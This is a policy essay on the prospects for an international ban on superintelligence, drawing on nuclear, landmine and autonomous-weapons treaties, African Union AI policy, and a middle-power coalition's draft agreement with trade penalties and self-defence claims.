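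Minerals come mostly from countries that support the nuclear ban. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have much more leverage over AI, but they oppose the nuclear ban, and Taiwan cannot join it. These three opponents rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, which a ban on superintelligence wouldn't require them to give up. Still, if they stayed out of a treaty negotiated without the major powers, it would include no country that makes advanced lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory.

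For a while, the campaign's best evidence came from finance. According to Muñoz's *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*, the number of banks, pension funds and other institutions with significant ties to nuclear weapon makers fell by a quarter between 2021 and 2024. It then rose from 260 to 301. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Investing in the Arms Race* found that investors held $709 billion of these companies' shares and bonds, $195 billion more than in the previous analysis. Part of that increase probably comes from higher share prices, since governments have been rearming.

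More than 100 institutions refuse at least some investments in nuclear weapon makers, up from 35 in 2014, according to Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction*. But others resumed investing when the business became more profitable, which suggests that it would be hard to keep investors away from AI.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments began discussing them in 2014, before OpenAI was founded. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where earlier negotiations failed to ban landmines.

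Austria has led a series of non-binding UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. In December 2023, 152 countries voted in favour and four against, and a year later the count was 166 to three. The United States supported both resolutions but voted against the next one in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported that 163 countries were in favour in autumn 2026. Support has stayed very high without the United States, but it has stopped growing.

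Far fewer governments have said they are ready to negotiate a treaty. More than 70 said so in September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute, which also organised the 2025 statement on superintelligence, held a forum in New York that month with Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. By the middle of the convention's Review Conference in November, campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

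The convention has 128 members, and any of them could block the decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. Russia and the United States objected to the wording, and by the last night the supporters had dropped the commitment to a binding result. At about two in the morning, they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia refused. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

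The members gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to write a text, and will decide later whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks its supporters will have to pursue one elsewhere.

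They could invite willing countries to negotiate separately, as Canada did in 1996. The resulting treaty would not bind Russia or the United States, but its members could adopt clear prohibitions by majority vote. The work in Geneva would still be useful to them, because nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

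Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have even more reason to avoid a consensus rule. If armies are already using autonomous weapons, people will die because of a two-year delay, but governments can still ban the weapons afterwards. If someone builds an uncontrollable superintelligence during those two years, it may be too late for a ban.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland, a small state, started the campaign for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. In 1958 it began asking the UN for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union then drafted most of the treaty, because both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

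The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats its members unequally. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) did not have to give up their weapons immediately. All the others promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, as well as good-faith negotiations on disarmament.

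Most countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons kept their promise not to acquire them. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. North Korea is the treaty's clearest failure. It joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

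The promise of technology worked fairly well for countries that wanted nuclear power and could pay for it. A South Korean company built four reactors in the UAE, which had agreed with the United States in 2009 not to enrich its own uranium. The reactors supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. But after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the exporting countries formed a group to restrict sales of the most sensitive equipment, even to members of the treaty. In 2008 the group allowed India, which had never joined the treaty, to buy reactors and fuel. After these decisions, countries that had given up the bomb had reason to question what they had gained by it.

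Disarmament has been less successful. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,187 now, but Washington and Moscow made most of those cuts under agreements with each other. The last of these expired in February 2026, leaving their strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

In 1995, when the NPT's original 25-year term ended, the members without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to insist on more. They could have renewed the treaty for another fixed period, but they agreed to extend it indefinitely in exchange for further promises, including a ban on nuclear tests and work towards a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction. The test ban is still not in force, and the Middle East zone has not been established.

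In May 2026, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

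MIRI's draft offers non-frontier states a similar bargain, in which their duties would begin soon after they joined, while the United States and China could delay or refuse later chip sales. To avoid the NPT's problems, non-frontier states could ask for specific amounts of computing power for medicine and education, with delivery dates. They could also make the agreement renewable, but a ban that lapsed whenever members disagreed would be dangerous. It would be safer to keep the limits on training permanent and make only the inspectors' access to smaller countries depend on the promised deliveries.

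### Stigma against one successful developer

The landmine and nuclear campaigns tried to influence countries that had not joined their treaties by creating a stigma, meaning disapproval strong enough to deter even countries for which the weapon is still legal. Stigma works best against using a weapon. An army can keep mines in a warehouse for decades without using them, and every minefield it doesn't lay saves people, whatever other armies do.

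Superintelligence might cause a catastrophe as soon as one developer builds it. Suppose ten labs each have an independent 30 percent chance of building it within some period. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. If five of them stop because of stigma, the chance falls only to 83 percent. If nine stop, it is still 30 percent. By contrast, if half of the world's armies stopped laying mines, casualties might fall by roughly half.

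The two weapons bans also suggest that countries give up weapons they don't need. Most generals thought they could win without anti-personnel mines, but the nuclear powers consider their bombs essential. A government that expected superintelligence to give it power over every other country would value it at least as much as nuclear weapons, so the landmine treaty's partial success is probably a poor guide to how a superintelligence ban would fare.

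A ban on superintelligence would not require anyone to give up a system they already have. A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding laser weapons before armies had deployed them widely, and both China and the United States later accepted it. But these lasers would not have decided a war, and no company had built its business around them.

Stigma could still influence the people and companies that a developer needs. In 1997, Human Rights Watch reported that 17 of the 47 American companies it had contacted about making landmine parts, including Motorola, had agreed to stop. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, ended production in 2016, although the United States had not joined the 2008 treaty banning them. In both cases, companies gave up a legal business in a country outside the ban. That business was a small part of their sales, though,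 and OpenAI could not give up frontier AI so easily.

Investors may have more influence over AI labs than over arms makers. Governments pay for nuclear weapons, whereas labs need private investors to cover enormous costs before they make a profit. If large pension funds and banks refused to finance training runs above a certain size, a lab would have to build more slowly or pay more for capital. But investors have recently returned to nuclear weapon makers, which suggests that it would take a legal prohibition, such as a rule against funding forbidden research, to keep them out of a much more profitable industry.

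Protests by thousands of employees led Google to decide in 2018 not to renew Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Work on superintelligence might be harder to transfer to other companies, because relatively few people know how to train the best models.

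Losing staff and money would also hurt labs that refused to stop. Suppose that five of the ten labs in the example stop, and the other five lose so many researchers and investors that each one's chance of success falls from 30 to 15 percent. The chance that at least one lab succeeds would then fall from 97 percent to about 56 percent, which is still far too high for anyone who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction.

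Stigma could also lead labs to take greater risks, because the first people to resign would probably be those most worried about safety. Supporters of a ban could reduce this problem by persuading whole teams to leave together. Developers working in secret for a government would feel little public pressure, so supporters would need inspectors to deal with them.

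## The African Union's AI policy and its bloc of votes

African governments have 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly and could provide many of the signatures for a treaty against superintelligence. They try to agree on common positions through the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states. (The extra member, the Sahrawi Republic, claims Western Sahara and has no seat at the UN.) The AU's texts on AI are mostly about bringing more of it to Africa, with very little about stopping anyone from building it.

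### How the African Union makes policy

The AU's highest body is the Assembly, where heads of state and government usually meet each February. The Executive Council, made up mostly of foreign ministers, decides many policies between summits, and the AU Commission in Addis Ababa drafts and administers them. A Peace and Security Council of 15 elected members deals with wars and coups.

The African Union (AU) can adopt regulations that bind every member and impose sanctions on members that ignore its decisions. In practice it has mostly punished governments that took power in coups or failed to pay their dues. The AU's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) gives members the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national policy, and most have not yet done so. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, based on a workshop with officials from 12 countries in March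 2026, lists fewer than 20 African countries with a national AI strategy.

AU treaties bind the countries that ratify them, but ratification is slow. The AU adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, and it came into force in 2023. The Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, took from 1996 to 2009 to come into force. It now has more than 40 parties, including South Africa, which had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them.

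African governments could write a similar treaty banning large training runs on their territory. They would give up little, because hardly anyone trains large models there, and labs would have fewer places to move to. But a delay of nine or thirteen years would make the treaty useless to anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

### The Continental AI Strategy of 2024

The Executive Council adopted the AU's AI strategy in Accra in July 2024. It covers 2025 to 2030 and has fifteen areas of action, from farming and schools to data centres and investment. Governments are supposed to write national strategies and raise money first, review their progress in 2027, and start the main projects in 2028.

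The strategy cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. If Africa captured 5 percent of that, it would gain $110 billion to $220 billion a year. The strategy therefore recommends more computing power, shared regional datasets, and AI that works in African languages.

The strategy's list of main risks includes water use, bias, job losses, disinformation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. A later chapter adds cyberattacks and the danger of a military system wrongly predicting a conflict and leading both sides to escalate. The strategy comes closest to superintelligence when it recommends that the AU Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It doesn't explain what those risks are or what governments should do about them. The Bennett School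 of Public Policy (2025) in Cambridge describes the AU's AI policy as extending to existential threats, but the strategy mentions them only in that phrase.

Another recommendation would be more useful to a ban. The AU wants an independent ethics board to review applications from research groups planning to develop new, large-scale AI systems with a significant effect on African societies. The board would examine a project before anyone built the system, which the EU's AI Act doesn't do. However, the strategy doesn't specify whether the board could refuse permission, and a lab in California wouldn't have to apply.

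In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the AU's human rights body, called on governments to keep AI under human control and to make this a principle of human rights law. Supporters of a ban could argue that a superintelligence nobody could control would violate that principle.

### The Kigali declaration and its $60 billion fund

Ministers and officials signed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025. The published list of signatories has 52 states, the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that promotes digital development. Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* puts the number of states at 49. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is not on the published list, perhaps because Rwanda, the host, supports the M23 rebellion there.

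The declaration, signed in Kigali, promises publicly controlled computing centres in every region of the continent, cheap access to them for universities and startups, and open African datasets. It also endorses a scientific panel of African experts to study the risks and benefits of AI. It does not address superintelligence or limits to training. Its preamble welcomes the results of earlier AI summits, including the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain, but does not repeat the warning in the statement Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed there that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

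The largest promise is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, with money from governments, companies and charities. If all of it went to data centres at the price of Stargate UAE, it would pay for two gigawatts, but the fund is also meant to support research, training and startups. Nine months after the summit, the money had not appeared. According to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026), governments had not agreed on who would pay or how to run the fund, and more than 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it.

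### The decisions of 2026

The Peace and Security Council held sessions on AI in June 2024, March 2025 and April 2026. Dersso and Habu (2026) write in *From Optimism to AI Realism* that the Council mainly expected AI to help with peace and development at the first session, but paid more attention to who controls the technology at the third. Both work for Amani Africa, a think tank in Addis Ababa that follows the Council closely.

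The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) from its April session affirms "Africa's sovereign right to harness artificial intelligence" for peace, security and development. The Council wants Africa to control its own AI technology, from data to computing power, and asked the AU Commission to speed up plans for an African AI fund. It is worried about cybercrime, disinformation, privacy and weapons. It supports "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats normally use about autonomous weapons, but the communiqué does not discuss superintelligence.

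The Council also supports policies that encourage technology transfer and the disclosure of source code, so that Africa can catch up. Disclosure would conflict with a ban like MIRI's, which tries to hold back more efficient training methods. If OpenAI had to publish the code it uses to train its models, anyone with enough chips could use its methods.

Other African decisions in 2026 also put access and independence first. In February the Assembly named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's champion for AI and digital health. In May, leaders at a summit in Nairobi adopted a "third path" for AI that would make Africa less dependent on the global technology powers, according to People Daily's *Forward Summit declaration*. The East African Community has committed its members to a regional AI fund, iAfrica reported. The African Development Bank and the UN's development agency have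 launched a separate $10 billion initiative, which they hope will help create up to 40 million jobs by 2035.

### Electricity, chips and data centres

Africa has far more votes and people than computing power, as its share of several world totals shows.

| | Africa's share |
|---|---|
| Votes in the UN General Assembly | 28% |
| Population | 18% |
| Electricity generation | 3% |
| Number of large data centres, 2023 | 1.8% |
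| Data centre capacity | less than 1% |

The population and the number of data centres come from the AU strategy, the capacity estimate from News Ghana, and the electricity figure from the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty*. The institute, a South African think tank, says about 600 million Africans have no electricity. It puts the continent's infrastructure needs at $130 billion to $170 billion a year, against current investment of $80 billion.

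A few projects would increase Africa's computing power. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and 12,000 more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. If each chip is about as powerful as an H100, the 15,000 would equal less than 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya that would start at 100 megawatts and might later grow to a gigawatt, about two-fifths of Kenya's peak demand for electricity.

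The most ambitious project is the Grand Inga dam in the Congo, which could produce 43.2 gigawatts, almost 50% more than all the world's AI data centres could draw in late 2025. But governments have been planning the full dam for decades, and the people and factories that lack power today would have a strong claim to its electricity.

These numbers help explain why the AU talks about access before restraint. A government that cannot keep its hospitals powered is unlikely to see American training runs as its most urgent problem. It may also suspect that a limit on computing power would make the present inequality permanent.

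If properly connected, Cassava's 3,000 chips in South Africa could in about four days perform the 10^24 operations that MIRI's draft forbids. South Africa would therefore have to register and monitor them, even though they are a tiny share of the world's chips.

### The African Group at the UN

Africa's 54 countries coordinate at the UN as the African Group. Members take turns speaking for the group, but each government decides how to vote.

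If a resolution on superintelligence met as much opposition as Russia's AI draft, it would need 114 votes for a two-thirds majority, and African countries voting together could provide nearly half of them. They could also defeat the resolution, since only 136 countries voted for or against Russia's draft, and at that turnout 46 opponents are enough to prevent a two-thirds majority.

African countries also hold three of the ten elected seats on the Security Council. They would need four other elected members to block a decision there by withholding their votes.

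A united position does not always succeed. Since 2005 the AU has demanded at least two permanent seats for Africa on the Security Council, with vetoes, but Africa still has none.

### The tax convention

The African Group had more success with international taxation. Most of the rules for taxing multinational companies come from the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. African governments wanted the UN to write them instead, because every country would then have a vote.

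In November 2024 Nigeria, on behalf of the African Group, introduced a resolution setting out the terms for negotiating a UN tax convention. The Second Committee approved it by 125 votes to 9, with 46 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. The opponents were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A year earlier, 48 countries, including the EU's members, had voted against an African resolution to begin work on the convention. No EU member voted against the final text in 2024.

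The European Union wanted the text to say that negotiators should decide by broad consensus. Nigeria answered that reopening the terms would cause needless delay. The committee voted 121 to 47 to keep the disputed paragraph, which had no such requirement. The African Group thus avoided the rule that later let Russia and the United States weaken the talks on autonomous weapons.

The General Assembly adopted the terms in December 2024 by 119 votes to 9. In February 2025 the American delegation walked out of the first negotiating session and invited others to follow, but the talks continued without it. Negotiators are due to deliver the convention in 2027, along with a first protocol on taxing services that companies sell across borders. The protocol could eventually help Kenya tax what its citizens pay for ChatGPT.

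The African Group won because all its members expected to gain revenue and it had prepared its case over several years. A ban on superintelligence offers them no comparable income. The tax convention can also work at least partly without the United States, because Kenya can tax sales inside Kenya without US agreement. But a ban without the United States would leave most frontier labs free to continue.

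### Divisions among African governments

African governments agree much more about investment than about who should control AI. Kenya, South Africa, Zambia and Burkina Faso all signed the Kigali declaration. But Kenya and South Africa then joined the September 2026 call for control of frontier models. In November, Zambia abstained on Russia's draft, which Burkina Faso co-sponsored.

Burkina Faso's choice probably had more to do with Russia than with AI. Its military rulers have moved closer to Moscow since the coups of 2022. The AU suspended the country after those coups, which keeps its government out of AU meetings but does not affect its vote at the UN, so the AU has little influence over how Burkina Faso votes there.

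The bloc has divided before when large powers were on opposite sides. When the General Assembly voted in March 2022 to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 28 of the 54 African countries supported the resolution, Eritrea opposed it, 17 abstained and eight did not vote. A resolution on superintelligence that the United States opposed and China supported could split them in much the same way. If both powers opposed it, African governments that supported it would risk offending both for a rule that brought them no direct benefit.

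### African arguments about a ban

African researchers and officials have mostly discussed control of AI, access to it and its effects on jobs, but some of their arguments also apply to a ban. Among the continent's leaders, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa has come closest to calling for one. On 13 September 2026 he asked the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, to create an international body for independent scientific evaluation of AI. He repeated developers' warnings that AI could escape human control, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). He wanted governments to move as fast as the technology, but he did not ask them to slow it down.

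Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan researcher who founded the ILINA Program in Nairobi, argues with colleagues that countries in the Global South need to care about highly capable AI even though companies elsewhere build it. Their argument supports giving African governments a place in any negotiations, because an accident with superintelligence would also affect countries that did not build it. It does not necessarily support a ban.

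Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who works in the United States, favors a similar policy for very different reasons. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres argue against trying to build artificial general intelligence, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. They prefer tools with a defined purpose. They also strongly criticize the movement that warns about human extinction, so a campaign based only on that warning would probably not attract them.

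Dersso and Habu want the Peace and Security Council to pay more attention to automation, because Africa has many young people and too few jobs. This concern could become an argument for a ban. If superintelligence replaced most workers, the United States could tax the companies that owned it and support the people who lost their jobs, but most African governments would have no such companies to tax.

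The main argument on the other side is sovereignty. Some policymakers and experts quoted by the Institute for Security Studies complain that the AU is trying to regulate technology that Africa does not own. They would probably object even more to a treaty that let foreign inspectors decide what Africans may build. Training a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a trillion tokens (pieces of words) would take about 4×10^22 operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is enough to need permission under MIRI's draft, so a Nigerian institute that wanted to build this model for Hausa and Yoruba would have to ask Washington and Beijing.

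The economic argument against a ban is weaker than it seems. Forecasts of what AI will do for Africa are enormous and inconsistent. Dersso and Habu cite reports of $2.9 trillion to $4.8 trillion by 2030, while the AU strategy puts the combined output of Africa's economies at about $3.4 trillion. The forecasts also cover AI in general. According to the OECD, successful use of AI in African farming depends mainly on good data, trusted advisers and affordable tools, not on frontier models. Under a ban, a farmer could keep using a crop-disease app, and a government could keep improving it within limits.

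### What a ban would have to offer

To win most African votes, a resolution or treaty would need to deliver computing power. Giving AU members the equivalent of 1 percent of the world's total in late 2025 would take about 171,000 H100 chips. The chips would need roughly 300 megawatts of electricity and cost about $9 billion at Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt. The largest American technology companies will spend over 70 times that amount on computing clusters in 2026.

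Chips on that scale could be used to break the ban, since together they could perform 10^24 operations in less than two hours. The treaty could require slow connections between them, which would still let schools, clinics and farmers use the chips to run finished models. African governments might see this as another restriction imposed from outside, but it would be easier to accept if the same rule applied to data centres in Texas.

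The treaty would also have to let African institutes train modest models in their own languages without permission from the United States or China. The ethics board that the AU proposed in 2024 could approve these projects under shared rules, and inspectors from other regions could check its work. The treaty could give African governments access to finished models and help in adapting them, instead of source code for training.

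African governments would also want a vote on the rules. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) describes global AI talks in which many countries formally take part but a few powers control the infrastructure and the agenda. MIRI's proposed Executive Council would make that imbalance official, because at first it would have only American and Chinese members. The AU already has its own seat in the G20, so it could also hold one on the Council, and its members could choose who filled it.

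Supporters of a ban could approach the AU before they have a treaty to offer. The Peace and Security Council has asked for a Common African Position on AI, and as of April 2026 the Commission was still preparing it. If the position included a paragraph on loss of control, African diplomats could cite it in later negotiations instead of negotiating a shared view from scratch. Kenya and South Africa, which have signed the September call, would be natural sponsors of the paragraph.

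## A draft agreement for a coalition of middle powers

A country that acts alone to withhold machines, data centres or customers will usually lose more than the United States or China does. Several countries acting together could do more damage and share the losses. In late 2025, Alex Amadori and colleagues published a draft agreement for such a group, *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper came from ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, and Conjecture, an AI safety company in London.

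MIRI's draft treaty starts with a deal between the United States and China. The coalition draft is about how other countries could pressure both governments to join a ban. It leaves the monitoring of chips and training runs to rules like MIRI's.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper from the same group, argues that middle powers have to act together because they have little chance of building superintelligence first and none of them could stop a superpower alone. The paper predicts that a race would end with one country dominating the rest, with humanity losing control of AI, or with a war started by a country that was falling behind. This prediction depends on AI becoming able to do most AI research itself. If progress stalls before then, the paper considers the future much harder to predict.

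### Trade controls, red lines and penalties

Members would first put export controls on AI hardware and software going to countries outside the coalition, and limit imports of AI services from them. For example, the Netherlands would withhold lithography machines from factories in non-member countries, and a Spanish bank might have to stop using ChatGPT. The export controls would make frontier AI harder to build, and the import limits would make it less profitable.

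The bank would need an alternative. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that middle powers commit their public sectors to buying from one another, which would give their technology companies steady customers. Brookings is worried about dependence on American and Chinese AI and does not propose a ban. Under a ban, the middle powers' companies could not train models beyond the agreed limits, so the bank would probably fall further behind its American competitors every year.

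The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for restricting trade with outsiders. Members agreed to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members from 2000. American chemical companies expected to lose about $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, so they lobbied the Senate to approve the convention, which it did in 1997. But those companies wanted to sell industrial chemicals and had no interest in making nerve gas, whereas OpenAI would have to give up its main project to get its European customers back.

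The draft then sets red lines for AI research, each with a fixed penalty, so outsiders would know the consequences of a violation in advance. As a country's research became more dangerous, members would move from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so the target could not retaliate against one country as the ringleader.

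Fixed penalties would save members from having to negotiate a response during a crisis. But members would first have to agree that someone had done something that triggers a penalty, and they would have no inspectors in the United States or China. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show that a lab has handed its research over to AI, so a government that feared the cost of an embargo could always ask for more proof.

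If the red lines followed MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, American and Chinese labs would already be far over them when the agreement took effect. Penalties would then start immediately, before members had any practice working together.

### The claim of self-defence

The last measure in the draft is military. Members would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that in extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence.

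The UN Charter forbids countries from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves. Article 51 recognises the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept that a country may strike first when an attack is about to happen. The traditional test comes from Daniel Webster, an American secretary of state in the 1840s, who wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

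A training run in Texas would not justify force under Webster's test, because nobody has aimed a weapon at another country, the lab probably intends no harm, and nobody can predict when a disaster would happen. Israel faced a similar difficulty in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor and argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, with the United States voting in favour.

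Some legal scholars want a looser test. *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity* proposes letting a state act against a grave threat that is still "non-imminent and latent", and calls this conclusion "undeniably controversial". The proposal concerns threats to use force, so it might cover a government that was building superintelligence to dominate others, but it would be harder to apply to a company that might lose control of its model.

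Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) discusses both conditions for responses to an armed attack. Members would have to show that nothing short of force would work, which would be difficult if a lab could copy its model to another site before a missile strike.

Members could not solve these problems by agreeing among themselves. A treaty doesn't take away the rights of countries that never joined it, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. *If Anyone Builds It* also relies on Article 51, in Article XII of its own draft treaty, and argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Countries that joined that treaty would at least have accepted the argument in advance, whereas the coalition would be using it against two governments that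 had rejected it.

Governments sometimes attack without a good legal case, as the United States and Israel have done in Iran, but Iran was a much weaker opponent. A coalition that bombed an American or Chinese data centre would be attacking a nuclear power, and could start the kind of war that the draft is supposed to prevent.

### Who could bring the agreement into force

The agreement would take effect only when its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, a government could sign without having to impose penalties or face the retaliation that would follow, and it would see how many others were willing to join.

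The table applies the rule to several groups, using approximate 2025 figures at market exchange rates. The first group is the 20 countries that the President of Finland listed as signatories of the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Enough to activate the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the September call | 15% | 6% | No |
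| The same countries and the rest of the EU | 25% | 9% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| African Union | 2–3% | 19% | No |
| EU and African Union | about 20% | 24% | Too close to call |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | 7% | 3% | No |

The September signatories would need more than a billion extra people, and only India or China could close that gap alone. If the whole EU joined, the group would have enough economic output but would still be nearly 900 million people short. Adding Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh as well would just cover the shortfall.

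The African Union, by contrast, will probably pass 20 percent of the world's population around 2030, but it would need a partner with an economy about the size of the EU's. African governments could therefore ask Europe for major concessions in return for joining, such as computing power and voting rights, which MIRI's draft does not guarantee them.

The EU and India could activate the agreement by themselves. They have concluded a free trade agreement, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why Europe Risks Losing its Strategic Moment*. But India did not sign the September call, and it wants more data centres. To join, it would have to accept limits on its own AI industry and a confrontation with Washington.

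The activation rule is based on size, which is a poor guide to leverage over AI. The four places that matter most for making advanced chips would fail both tests. A coalition of the EU and India would pass, but it would control ASML's machines without controlling TSMC's processors or South Korea's memory, so its embargo would take years to slow an American lab.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had a more relevant threshold. To take effect, it needed at least 11 members that together used two-thirds of the world's supply of those chemicals. A superintelligence agreement could similarly require members that together make a certain share of the world's AI chips or of the machines used to manufacture them. That would delay the agreement, perhaps indefinitely, but if it took effect, even its first penalties would hurt their targets.

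### Free riding

If the coalition prevented a catastrophe, every country would benefit, including those that had contributed nothing. Brazil, for example, could stay out, keep buying American AI and hope that Europe and India succeeded without it. Economists call this free riding. If every government reasoned this way, the coalition would never form.

The activation rule solves part of this problem, because no signatory gives anything up until enough others have signed. The trade restrictions are meant to solve the rest by making non-members worse off, but they would barely affect Brazil, which buys no lithography machines and sells few AI services abroad. If Taiwan and South Korea joined, Brazil could lose its supply of AI chips and would have a much stronger reason to join too.

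Members could also free ride after joining. A government could announce an embargo and then let its companies trade through a third country. Malaysia's missing import records would make this easy. Each violation would save a few jobs at home and do little damage to the coalition. The coalition would need to inspect its own members' customs offices as well as other countries' data centres.

### Retaliation and American protection

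Members would impose penalties together, but the target could still retaliate against them one by one. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, worth about 3 percent of its GDP, while Canada's sales there were worth nearly a fifth of its GDP. If the United States closed its market to both, Canada would suffer far more. To share that loss, the other members would have to compensate Canadian companies or buy the goods those companies could no longer sell.

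The EU can retaliate as a group under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law. It allows customs duties and restrictions on trade in goods and services, intellectual property rights and foreign investment, according to *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A large majority of EU governments can approve these measures, so a single country can't block them. But the law doesn't cover Canada or India, and a coalition would need something similar for all its members.

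Europe has often preferred to avoid such a fight. In July 2025 it accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports and shelved its planned retaliation. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the deal partly by citing security and Ukraine. If Europe accepted a tariff partly to keep American support for Ukraine, it seems unlikely to embargo the United States over AI.

Eleven of the 20 signatories of the September call belong to NATO, and Australia has a separate defence treaty with the United States. Estonia and Latvia border Russia, so the threat of losing American protection would probably worry them more than any tariff.

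That protection has become less certain. ECFR's *After the rupture* (2026) describes the United States as retreating from its role as guarantor of the international order while using displays of force, including in Greenland, part of the Danish kingdom. Countries that expect less help from Washington have less to lose by defying it. This argument is stronger for Denmark or Canada than for Estonia, which has no good substitute for American troops if Russia attacks.

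One critic of the draft pointed out that Washington could offer members separate deals, which would reward countries that left early. A co-author agreed that the first version did not deal with this problem and suggested very heavy penalties for countries that left. Such penalties might keep members in the coalition, but would also make governments more reluctant to join.

### Evidence from sanctions on Russia and Iran

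Few sanctions have had better conditions for success than those imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The countries that imposed them, including the United States, Japan and the members of the EU, produce more than half of the world's GDP, while Russia produces about 2 percent. They froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves and cut off much of its supply of advanced technology. Russia's economy shrank slightly in 2022, but it grew by around 4 percent in each of the next two years, helped by military spending, and the war continued.

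Russia found other customers and suppliers. It provided about 2 percent of India's imported oil before the war and more than a third soon after it began. Russia also used a "shadow fleet" of tankers that avoid Western shipping services. A paper published by the President of Ukraine put this fleet at over 400 ships and proposed that the coalition sanction all of them.

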